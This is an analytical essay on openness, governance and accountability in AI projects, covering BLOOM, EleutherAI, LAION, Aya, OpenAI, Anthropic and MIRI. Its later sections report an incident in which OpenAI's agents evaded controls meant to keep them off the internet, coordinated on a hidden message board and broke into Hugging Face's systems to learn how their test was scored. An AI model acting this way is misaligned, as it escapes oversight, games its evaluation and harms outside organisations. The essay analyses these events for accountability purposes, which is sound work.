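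BigScience couldn't withdraw BLOOM after releasing it. The licence makes the copyright permission irrevocable for users who keep to its terms. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and says users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but someone with a copy on their own computer could ignore both provisions.

The organisers asked for criticism after the release. One user, replying to a post by yjernite in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, objected to the rule that anyone publishing text generated by BLOOM must disclose that a machine wrote it. The rule would affect research on steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Others kept asking whether BLOOM was open at all, and on an open-source forum, a commenter under *Report from BLOOM working group* called its licence proprietary.

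BigScience responded to the confusion with a clearer licence, OpenRAIL-M, that developers could use for any model, as it explained when it published the text. A follow-up project, BigCode, then added a requirement that anyone sharing an altered model keep the model card or write one at least as good, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). These corrections mainly helped later projects, because people who already had BLOOM could keep using it under the old terms.

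### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord chat server. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had not published. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that members started projects themselves, recruited volunteers and then asked for a share of the group's computing power, which donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave provided.

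Discussion at EleutherAI was more open than at BigScience, where people needed an invitation to the chat. But EleutherAI made decisions less formally. Phang and colleagues don't describe a vote or committee that approved releases, so the people leading each project probably had the most say.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends releasing large models on the grounds that many well-funded organisations were already building them. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. It also rejected delay as a solution. Leahy told VentureBeat that a release would let academics and others with few resources study these models, and would help EleutherAI do its own safety research.

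This argument is weakest in its estimate of who does the damage. Withholding EleutherAI's model would hardly affect a government that wants to spread propaganda, because a government can train its own, but a small-time scammer can't. If scammers and harassers cause much of the harm, withholding a model could prevent some of it, and a release meant to help people with few resources would also help scammers and harassers. The argument's estimate is most plausible for models that are far less capable than those of the leading companies, as EleutherAI's were.

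Phang and colleagues write that the group seriously considered the risks of its major releases but couldn't check every discussion in the same way. It relied on community norms to keep people from sharing dangerous information. On a public chat server, relying on norms is close to letting any one contributor decide what to release, because others may copy a dangerous method before a moderator sees the post.

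Relying on volunteers also slowed projects down, because some lost interest or delivered their work late. Phang and colleagues thought the group needed better ways to reward good contributions. Becoming a nonprofit in 2023 let EleutherAI pay staff and gave it directors who are legally responsible for it. The change also gave outsiders an organisation to question, but it came after EleutherAI had published its best-known early models. Stella Biderman later defended its early releases in a statement to the US Senate, arguing that keeping models like GPT-3 private had held back research on their limitations and biases.

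### LAION's withdrawal and repair of its dataset

LAION, a German nonprofit association, publishes datasets for training AI. Its largest, LAION-5B, listed more than 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION ran filters to remove illegal material before releasing the dataset. Developers then used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, a report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), showed that the filters had missed some child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION's datasets. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION took its datasets down the day the report came out, saying in a notice that it was acting "in an abundance of caution" (LAION, 2023). After speaking to Hamburg's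 data protection commissioner, it also told users that European law required them to delete the illegal data immediately.

LAION took eight months to repair the dataset. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada gave it lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from files and used to identify them, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had calculated hashes for its own images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could check them against the lists without opening any illegal image. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and published the cleaned dataset in August 2024. Users must now give their affiliation and agree to research use to download it.

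LAION had no way to recall old copies. LAION (2024) urged their owners to switch to the new version or use it to find and delete the entries LAION had removed. Deleting the links would not change any model already trained on the images.

LAION wrote that it took "full accountability" for the accuracy of its datasets, but in the same post it disclaimed responsibility for whatever people can access through the links. It complained that it had learned about the findings from the press only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. An earlier private warning would have let LAION remove the links sooner. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that competition had led to many AI projects being "effectively rushed to market". He later praised LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source,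 researchers say*.

### Aya: volunteers in a company's project

The research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models, led the Aya project. Volunteers wrote and corrected examples to teach a model to follow instructions in many languages. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that 2,997 participants from 110 countries produced about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers also helped to coordinate the work and report on it, and *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) lists both Cohere employees and members of Cohere's volunteer community as authors.

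Contributing to the dataset did not give volunteers control over the model. For instance, the developers had to leave Wolof out of training, although volunteers had written examples in it. Cohere led the project and employed some of the people building the model, so it was probably also in the best position to decide on the release.

Volunteers could have refused to contribute, but few had much power on their own. They produced about 68 pairs each on average, so if 100 typical contributors had withdrawn their work over a safety concern, the dataset would have lost only about 3%. A handful of people working on a rare language might have been able to stop the model from learning it well, but not to stop the release.

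### Who could stop a release or undo it?

| Project | Could a minority block the release? | Who decided? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Members could object but had no clear veto | Working groups by consensus, with help from Hugging Face | No |
| EleutherAI before 2023 | Not under any formal rule | Probably the people leading each project | No |
| LAION | Unclear | The association, in its own name | Only by removing its own copies |
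| Aya | Volunteers could only withhold their work | Probably Cohere | Not once others had copies |

None of these projects seems to have given a named person the job of approving or refusing a release, though LAION and Cohere were at least organisations a regulator could contact.

A minority's power also depends on what happens if people can't agree. BigScience had a grant, a deadline and a stated goal, so an unresolved dispute would probably have ended in a release. If the group had required evaluators to approve the finished model, the same dispute would have delayed the release.

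A group that isn't sure about a model could first run it on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off. This costs money, which volunteer projects often don't have, whereas if they publish the weights, users pay to run the model themselves.

### Does wide participation make releases safer?

The best evidence that broad participation helps comes from BigScience. The project brought in ethicists and social scientists, and held a week-long event at which 30 legal scholars studied the laws that might apply. A small team of engineers might not have written the charter or the licence. Akiki and colleagues say that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model, but not while meeting the project's goals of responsibility and inclusivity. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 language model projects, credits BigScience with pioneering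 norms for governing and licensing open models. This is good evidence that participation changed the terms of the release, but we can't tell from it whether BLOOM, the resulting model, caused less harm than it would have if a small team had built it.

Adding more people doesn't help if they lack the right knowledge, despite the open-source saying, repeated by Phang and colleagues, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Many people had used LAION-5B in the year or more that it was public before Thiel's report. But most of them didn't have the lists of hashes, and opening images to check for abuse could itself be a crime. Thiel had the right tools to establish how serious the problem was, but he could do so only because LAION had published the dataset.

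A common objection is that contributors favour release because they want people to use their work. Akiki and colleagues report that people joined BigScience because they believed in its vision or hoped for benefits such as visibility, jobs and co-authorship. Most of these benefits are easier to get if the project publishes something. EleutherAI's founders set out to make a model like GPT-3 public, so people who thought that was dangerous had little reason to join. A group can therefore include people from dozens of countries and professions who nearly all agree on the most important safety question, whether to release the model.

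Volunteers usually have less to gain from a release than employees with shares, and they can act against their own project's interests, as LAION did when it withdrew its best-known dataset within a day, though it had little choice because the material was illegal. Withholding a finished model that was dangerous but lawful would be harder, and none of these four projects offers an example. Volunteers would be more likely to withhold such a model if some of its reviewers had nothing to gain from publication and the rules required their approval.

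## Openness: of research, of governance and of reasons

EleutherAI let anyone download its models, but outsiders could not easily tell who had approved each release. People use the word "open" for at least four practices, and an organisation can adopt one without the others:

- Openness of research means publishing methods, code, data or a model's weights.
- Openness of governance means publishing who holds power and under what rules.
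- Openness of reasons means explaining why someone made a particular decision.
- Open participation means letting outsiders take part in the work or watch it from inside.

| Kind of openness | An organisation that has practised it | What the same organisation kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Research | DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models | Its governance structure and any safety framework |
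| Governance | Anthropic's prospectus lists who holds each class of voting shares | The weights of its Claude models |
| Reasons | OpenAI explained in 2019 why it was withholding its largest GPT-2 model | That model's weights, for nine months |
| Participation | OpenAI is bringing four outside assessors into the company | The full mandate of its board's safety committee |

DeepSeek is the clearest example. Anyone can run and alter its models, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the company an F for governance and accountability.

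### Bostrom's argument about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom asked whether more openness would be good for the world. He mostly meant openness of research, and he judged it by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good.

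Bostrom thinks openness probably speeds up research. When one developer chooses to publish, others can use its ideas at almost no cost. A law forcing everyone to publish might have the opposite effect, because companies invest less in ideas they can't profit from alone. They would still have some reasons to invest, since copying takes time and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for advanced AI, but it also brings the benefits sooner, which matters to people alive today because almost 1% of them die each year. He expects only a modest change in speed, so he gives this part of the argument little weight.

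Bostrom gives much more weight to competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose making a finished AI system safe takes another six months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still be first. If publication has cut its lead to two months, a less careful competitor will overtake it during that work. The leader faces the same difficulty if safety makes a system less capable. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a large lead could use the safe one and stay ahead.

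Openness also lets outside experts look for dangers. They could use the same access to make AI more powerful, so the two effects might cancel out. Bostrom suggests that outside scrutiny may help safety more, because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability. They will quickly notice if a model can't write working code, but may miss a hidden flaw for years. Outsiders may also care more about safety because they don't profit from the product. But if a developer is already unusually careful, outside help could lower the standard.

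On the political problem, Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's argument for OpenAI's original plan, that if everyone has AI, no small group can have "AI superpower". Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but adds that it makes worldwide coordination harder. If a future technology lets an attacker do damage that nobody can defend against, the danger grows with the number of people who have it. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because developers who share code would share its flaws.

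Bostrom concludes that developers should be open about safety methods, and he generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. Publishing science and code when advanced AI is close could increase the risk of catastrophe. Earlier publication may do little harm, because the results would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But a developer that keeps the option to stop publishing later can't use its early openness as a credible promise to share the benefits.

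People who fear concentrated power more than a reckless competitor can reject this conclusion. Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people feared leaving a few developers to create AGI and determine its values. They would see the developer with a nine-month lead as a danger, and secrecy as a way of protecting that lead.

Events since 2017 also cast doubt on whether secrecy preserves the option to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had added conditions about what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, yet they still feel unable to wait. Keeping weights private has clearly not given the leaders the slack Bostrom hoped for, though he could reply, perhaps rightly, that the race would be even closer if they published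 everything. Ideas also spread without publication, for example when researchers change employers.

### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. About three weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 in response to Musk's lawsuit.

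Sutskever had a safety reason for sharing less. He was discussing an essay which argued that if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. OpenAI had also never promised to publish all its work. But although it was fairly open about its research at that time, it was much less open about its reasons, and people who joined or donated because of its openness did not know that its leaders expected to reduce it.

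In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text convincingly. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

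Some researchers objected that they could not check OpenAI's claims about the danger of GPT-2 without the full model, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the largest version in August 2019, so OpenAI could achieve less by continuing to withhold the original. Still, OpenAI was unusually open about its reasons for the staged release. It named a risk, gave outsiders smaller models to study and then reported whether it had seen the harm it feared.

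OpenAI shared less with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, and less still with GPT-4. For GPT-3, in 2020, it published a detailed paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. For GPT-4, in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily test these reasons when they are given together. Competition is a reason to hide such details from Google, but not from a regulator that had agreed to keep them confidential. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2, but kept its most capable models closed.

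### MIRI's decision not to publish by default

In November 2018, MIRI announced a stricter policy of keeping most new results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Most research groups do the opposite and release a result unless there is a reason to hold it back.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons. Work meant to make AI safer might also help others build more powerful systems. Researchers could think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. They would also spend less time explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders.

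These reasons suit a small group whose ideas might be dangerous, but keeping the research private meant that outsiders could no longer judge or correct it. In late 2020 MIRI told supporters that its private research programme had largely failed. Donors had to take the word of the people who had run the programme, just as they had when told it was promising. People who haven't seen the work can't tell whether outside critics would have found the problems sooner or would have misunderstood half-finished ideas and wasted the researchers' time.

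MIRI was open in other ways. It publishes its tax filings and had publicly explained its secrecy. A donor in 2019 could therefore find out how much MIRI spent and why it was not publishing, but not what most of its new research had found.

### What the transparency and safety indices measure

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers score developers on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the best of the first ten companies scored between 47 and 54.

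The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it then fell to 40, and that companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. The fall is partly a result of new criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, adding new ones on subjects such as how developers acquire data. It also reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. That is a much bigger drop than the average, so the new criteria probably don't explain all of it.

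Some companies also help the researchers more than others. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, seven submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that the researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company's business model also seems to affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for information about how they build their models.

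This index mainly measures openness of research. A company could score well by describing its data, computing power and test results in detail, even if nobody outside it knew which of its executives could stop a release.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety practices more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including ten on information sharing and four on governance and accountability. The table compares the overall scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The maximum score is 4.3, equivalent to an A+.

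| Developer | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D |
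| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | D- |

Six of the seven developers in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions improved over the year. Since the December 2025 edition, however, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and only Meta's has risen. The institute changed its indicators between July 2025 and July 2026, so small differences mean little.

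The experts worked from public material and a voluntary survey of the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the survey for the December edition. A developer with good but unpublished rules may therefore get a worse grade than it deserves, although outsiders can hardly give it credit for rules they can't see. The evidence for the July 2026 edition stops at 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

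A letter grade also gives little detail about governance. A reader can't learn from Anthropic's B whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust could stop a release. The experts' written findings are more useful because they identify problems that a C or a C- does not show. The experts found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

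### Which governance documents are public

Much of what outsiders know about how Anthropic is controlled became public because the company wanted to sell shares. Before that, people had to rely on descriptions of its trust. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* counted three public sources: Anthropic's own account, an article by Morley and colleagues on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and a report in Vox. Its author complained that these sources did not make clear how stockholders could overrule the trust.

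Anthropic's main agreements were still unpublished on 7 October 2026, when loops described the company's structure. Anthropic filed its prospectus 19 days later with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, says these include the charter, the bylaws, the investors' rights agreement and the trust and founder agreements. The exhibits also include irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei cast the votes of two charities that own shares. Employees lose their special voting stock if they go to work for a competitor.

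Anthropic disclosed all this under rules that exist to protect investors. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can question a company's drafts before the public sees them. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June and amended it confidentially five times, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A company may black out contract terms that it treats as confidential if they are not material, or important to an investor. Anthropic blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. If two directors opposed a release on safety grounds, the company would probably not have to tell investors unless the dispute threatened the business, even though the public might care a great deal.

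| Document | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Public | Public |
| Agreements about control | The memorandum with California is public, but the contract between the Foundation and the company is not | The trust and founder agreements have been public since October 2026; the earlier voting agreement may not be |
| Mandate of the board's safety committee | Public only in outline | Unclear |
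| Minutes and votes of the board and its committees | Not public | Not public |
| Report on progress towards the mission | Due by late October 2026; unclear whether it has appeared | Published in 2026 |

Minutes, which companies rarely publish, are the biggest gap in openness about governance. Delaware law normally lets only stockholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, demand to see them. Without minutes or something similar, outsiders may know that a committee can stop a model but not whether it has ever voted on one.

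A company can also disclose that a rule exists but keep its content secret. The Future of Life Institute found that the size of OpenAI's old cap on investors' profits was not transparent, so readers could not calculate when the charity would start to receive profits above the cap.

Publishing reasons is harder than publishing a charter, because someone has to write them for each decision. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a partial attempt. In it, the company assesses its own progress towards five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and the trust adds about two pages of commentary at the end. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But a yearly report arranged by aims does not explain a single decision well, such as why the company released a model in June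 instead of waiting until August.

### Does security require secrecy?

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, but these apply mostly to what a model can do and how it does it, and much less to who made a decision.

| Information | Would publication help an attacker? | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a dangerous model | Yes, and nobody could recall them | A summary of the tests |
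| Details of an unrepaired software flaw | Yes, until someone repairs it | The details, after the repair |
| Exact questions in a safety test | Yes, because others could train a model to pass it | What the test measures and the result |
| Who approved a release, and by what vote | Very little | All of it, at once |
| The rule they applied | Very little | All of it, at once |
| Directors' financial interests | No | All of them, at once |

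Suppose a new model finds a way into software that thousands of hospitals use, and a safety committee votes four to one to delay the release. The company must hide the flaw until the hospitals have repaired it. It can still announce that the committee voted four to one to delay a model because its protections against cyberattacks had failed a required test. This would show the public that the committee had the power to delay a model and used it, while telling an attacker almost nothing useful.

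Publishing the reasons for a decision can reveal more than publishing names and rules. If a company announces that it delayed a model because of the model's hacking ability, competitors learn what is now possible and may speed up. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. A company could give the public a general reason at first and give a regulator the full one.

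Publishing names also has risks. Junior testers could face harassment or approaches from foreign spies, and a company can protect them by naming only the executives and directors responsible for the decision. Investors may also put pressure on a director they know opposed a launch. But the names of the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are already public, and executives and large investors are likely to hear how a vote went anyway, so secrecy mainly prevents everyone else from supporting the dissenter.

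The case for privacy is stronger while a committee is still deliberating. A director who expects every remark to appear in a newspaper may not ask a basic question or admit to changing her mind. A tester may soften a warning that could later appear in a lawsuit. If every meeting is public, members may settle the matter beforehand in private calls, and the published record would then be less informative than honest minutes kept confidential for a while.

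Central banks have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee announces its decision and each member's vote on the same day. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the committee's debates before and after it agreed to release transcripts in 1993. The paper found signs that less experienced members prepared better but also conformed more, and that the better preparation probably mattered more.

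The Future of Life Institute similarly publishes its panel's average grades and main findings but keeps each expert's grades confidential. Confidentiality protects candour in a group of seven, but less so in a group of five whose members' opinions are well known.

An AI developer could not copy the Federal Reserve's timetable exactly, because a model from five years ago is usually obsolete. It could publish the decision, the rule and the vote on the day of a release, and a summary of the reasons and objections within about three months. It could leave out a flaw that was still dangerous by then, as long as someone outside the company had seen the full record and confirmed that the omission was justified.

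## Accountability: who must explain a safety decision, and to whom

Outsiders can learn how a safety committee voted without anyone having to answer their questions about the vote. Accountability requires more than that. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes it as a relationship with five parts:

- An actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question.
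- A forum is the person or body to which the actor must answer.
- The actor owes the forum an explanation that justifies its conduct.
- The forum can ask questions and then pass judgement.
- The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, dismissal or a damaged reputation.

Suppose a manager forgets to close a network connection before a test, and the model damages a bank's computers. The manager is responsible because closing the connection was her job. The company is transparent if it publishes the test logs, and liable if a court orders it to compensate the bank. It could publish the logs and pay the bank without asking who left the connection open. The manager is accountable only if someone, such as a board committee, can make her explain what happened and then decide what to do about it.

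Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing Bovens, add that recording who made a decision does no more than make that person answerable. They call the name "decoration" if the record can't lead to any consequences.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face attack

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

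People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which mostly refers to the people involved by role.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew or decided | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Whom the team told |
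| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to the cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it | Who received this advice and chose to continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and OpenAI took it offline | Whether anyone told the board's safety committee |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence |
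| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the test | Who gave the order |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | Who made the decision |

OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting to discover that its agents had probably attacked another company. The people in charge lacked information that was available inside OpenAI. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents was significant. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded it could have responded earlier, "with the benefit of hindsight".

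The on-call staff's advice on 27 June may have been understandable. The test asked models to hack with the usual safeguards turned off, so suspicious network activity could have looked like part of the exercise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff determined the test could continue, but OpenAI wrote only that they "advised" it. If they were advising, either someone more senior decided to continue or the test continued without anyone deciding. An outside investigator would need to know which happened before judging anyone.

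The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because responders had found a serious compromise two days earlier. OpenAI had responded by removing the shared password the agents had used and blocking the weaknesses it knew about, but agents reached the internet by another route the day after the restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a developer carries into its next stage of work. OpenAI took on review debt when it resumed testing before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing together.

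Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees had also emailed top executives a more general warning months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages but did not identify the two employees, and the names of the executives who replied are not public. Other employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. A forum could therefore question these two people, though their role does not show that either approved the restart.

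The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about the attack by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced a review with the committee's oversight. OpenAI has not disclosed when it first told the committee, or whether the committee heard about the May sighting, the June alert or the restart. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response. If the committee learned of these events only after the attack, its members could help to judge the decisions but not change them.

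### Who investigated, and what they examined

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside lawyers and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. It also asked two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited the nonprofits' review to 7–13 July. That period excluded the May sighting and the advice of 27 June.

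The two nonprofits still learned a great deal within those limits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and their 91-page report was more than twice as long as OpenAI's own. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring. This corrected the common belief that the agents had done it to steal the test's answers, which they could already produce.

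But the reviewers were short of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers spent six days on site, up from the two OpenAI first allowed. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Neither report explains why people at OpenAI made their choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained no employee's reasoning. Outsiders therefore know less about who at OpenAI was responsible for which parts of the test than about how the agents divided up the attack. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive,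 had asked OpenAI to release complete records for independent researchers to study. As the victim, his company had a strong claim to an explanation, but it could not make OpenAI hand over its internal messages.

### What consequences followed

Under OpenAI's new rules, when an automated monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, the staff it pages have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when a test continued unless someone stopped it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate systems or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear during the summer.

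It is not publicly known whether anyone lost a job or pay because of the decisions made before the attack. The critic Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI should replace its management, and that the board should be liable if it did nothing. He was reacting to the Times report, which gave employees' accounts of the warnings but did not establish what the directors knew.

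Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the attack. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said all three had violated its policies on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff had found that some of the three used disappearing messages in chats with an outside researcher. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing people for being too open with investigators.

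In their published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the SSC directly because that committee oversees safety. They denied leaking to the press and wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The committee could question both sides in private and see the evidence, which makes it a better forum for this dispute than social media. It is unclear whether the committee has replied.

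California's suit could bring the most serious formal consequences. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can compel testimony and order penalties, so it is the only forum so far that could both force OpenAI to explain itself and act on the explanation.

### The four tests in "Who Can Say No?"

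Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly who inside it can stop a dangerous project, and who outside it can check the decision. To prevent vague answers, they require each answer to contain four things:

1. A named person who owns the decision. A committee or job title is not enough.
2. The date when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
3. A number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions people challenged.
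4. A stop that someone has used, or tested in front of an independent observer. If neither has happened, the developer must say so.

They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A count of stops can mislead, because many stops might mean alert supervisors or poor earlier checks.

Applied to the two developers with the most elaborate governance, the tests give mixed results.

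| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | The SSC's members are public, but no one person owns a release decision, and nobody has been named for the restart of 7 July | The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports |
| Date | October 2025, for the SSC's current rights | February 2026, for the current safety policy |
| Number | Two formal requests to delay models | No known count of challenged or changed decisions |
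| Stop used or tested | Used, according to the SSC's chair | No publicly known case of the board or trust stopping a model |

OpenAI does better on the last two tests largely because Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, had to testify in Elon Musk's suit. Anthropic's directors may have delayed models too, but nobody has questioned them under oath. Anthropic has reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. These figures don't show how often anyone challenged a decision to run the models.

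OpenAI's results also apply only to releases. The decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack were about internal testing, for which OpenAI has not named a decision-maker and is still working out who may decide what. A developer could therefore pass all four tests for its public products and fail them for the more dangerous models it has not released.

None of this shows that a developer that passes the tests will be safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the theories they draw on do not establish that their proposals will work. Three of them disclose that they develop tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

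### Would naming people encourage blame?

If a named person must answer for every decision, people may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. An AI executive might delay a useful medical model for six months because nobody will blame her for the patients it could have helped. She might also order extra tests that look careful but can't detect the danger.

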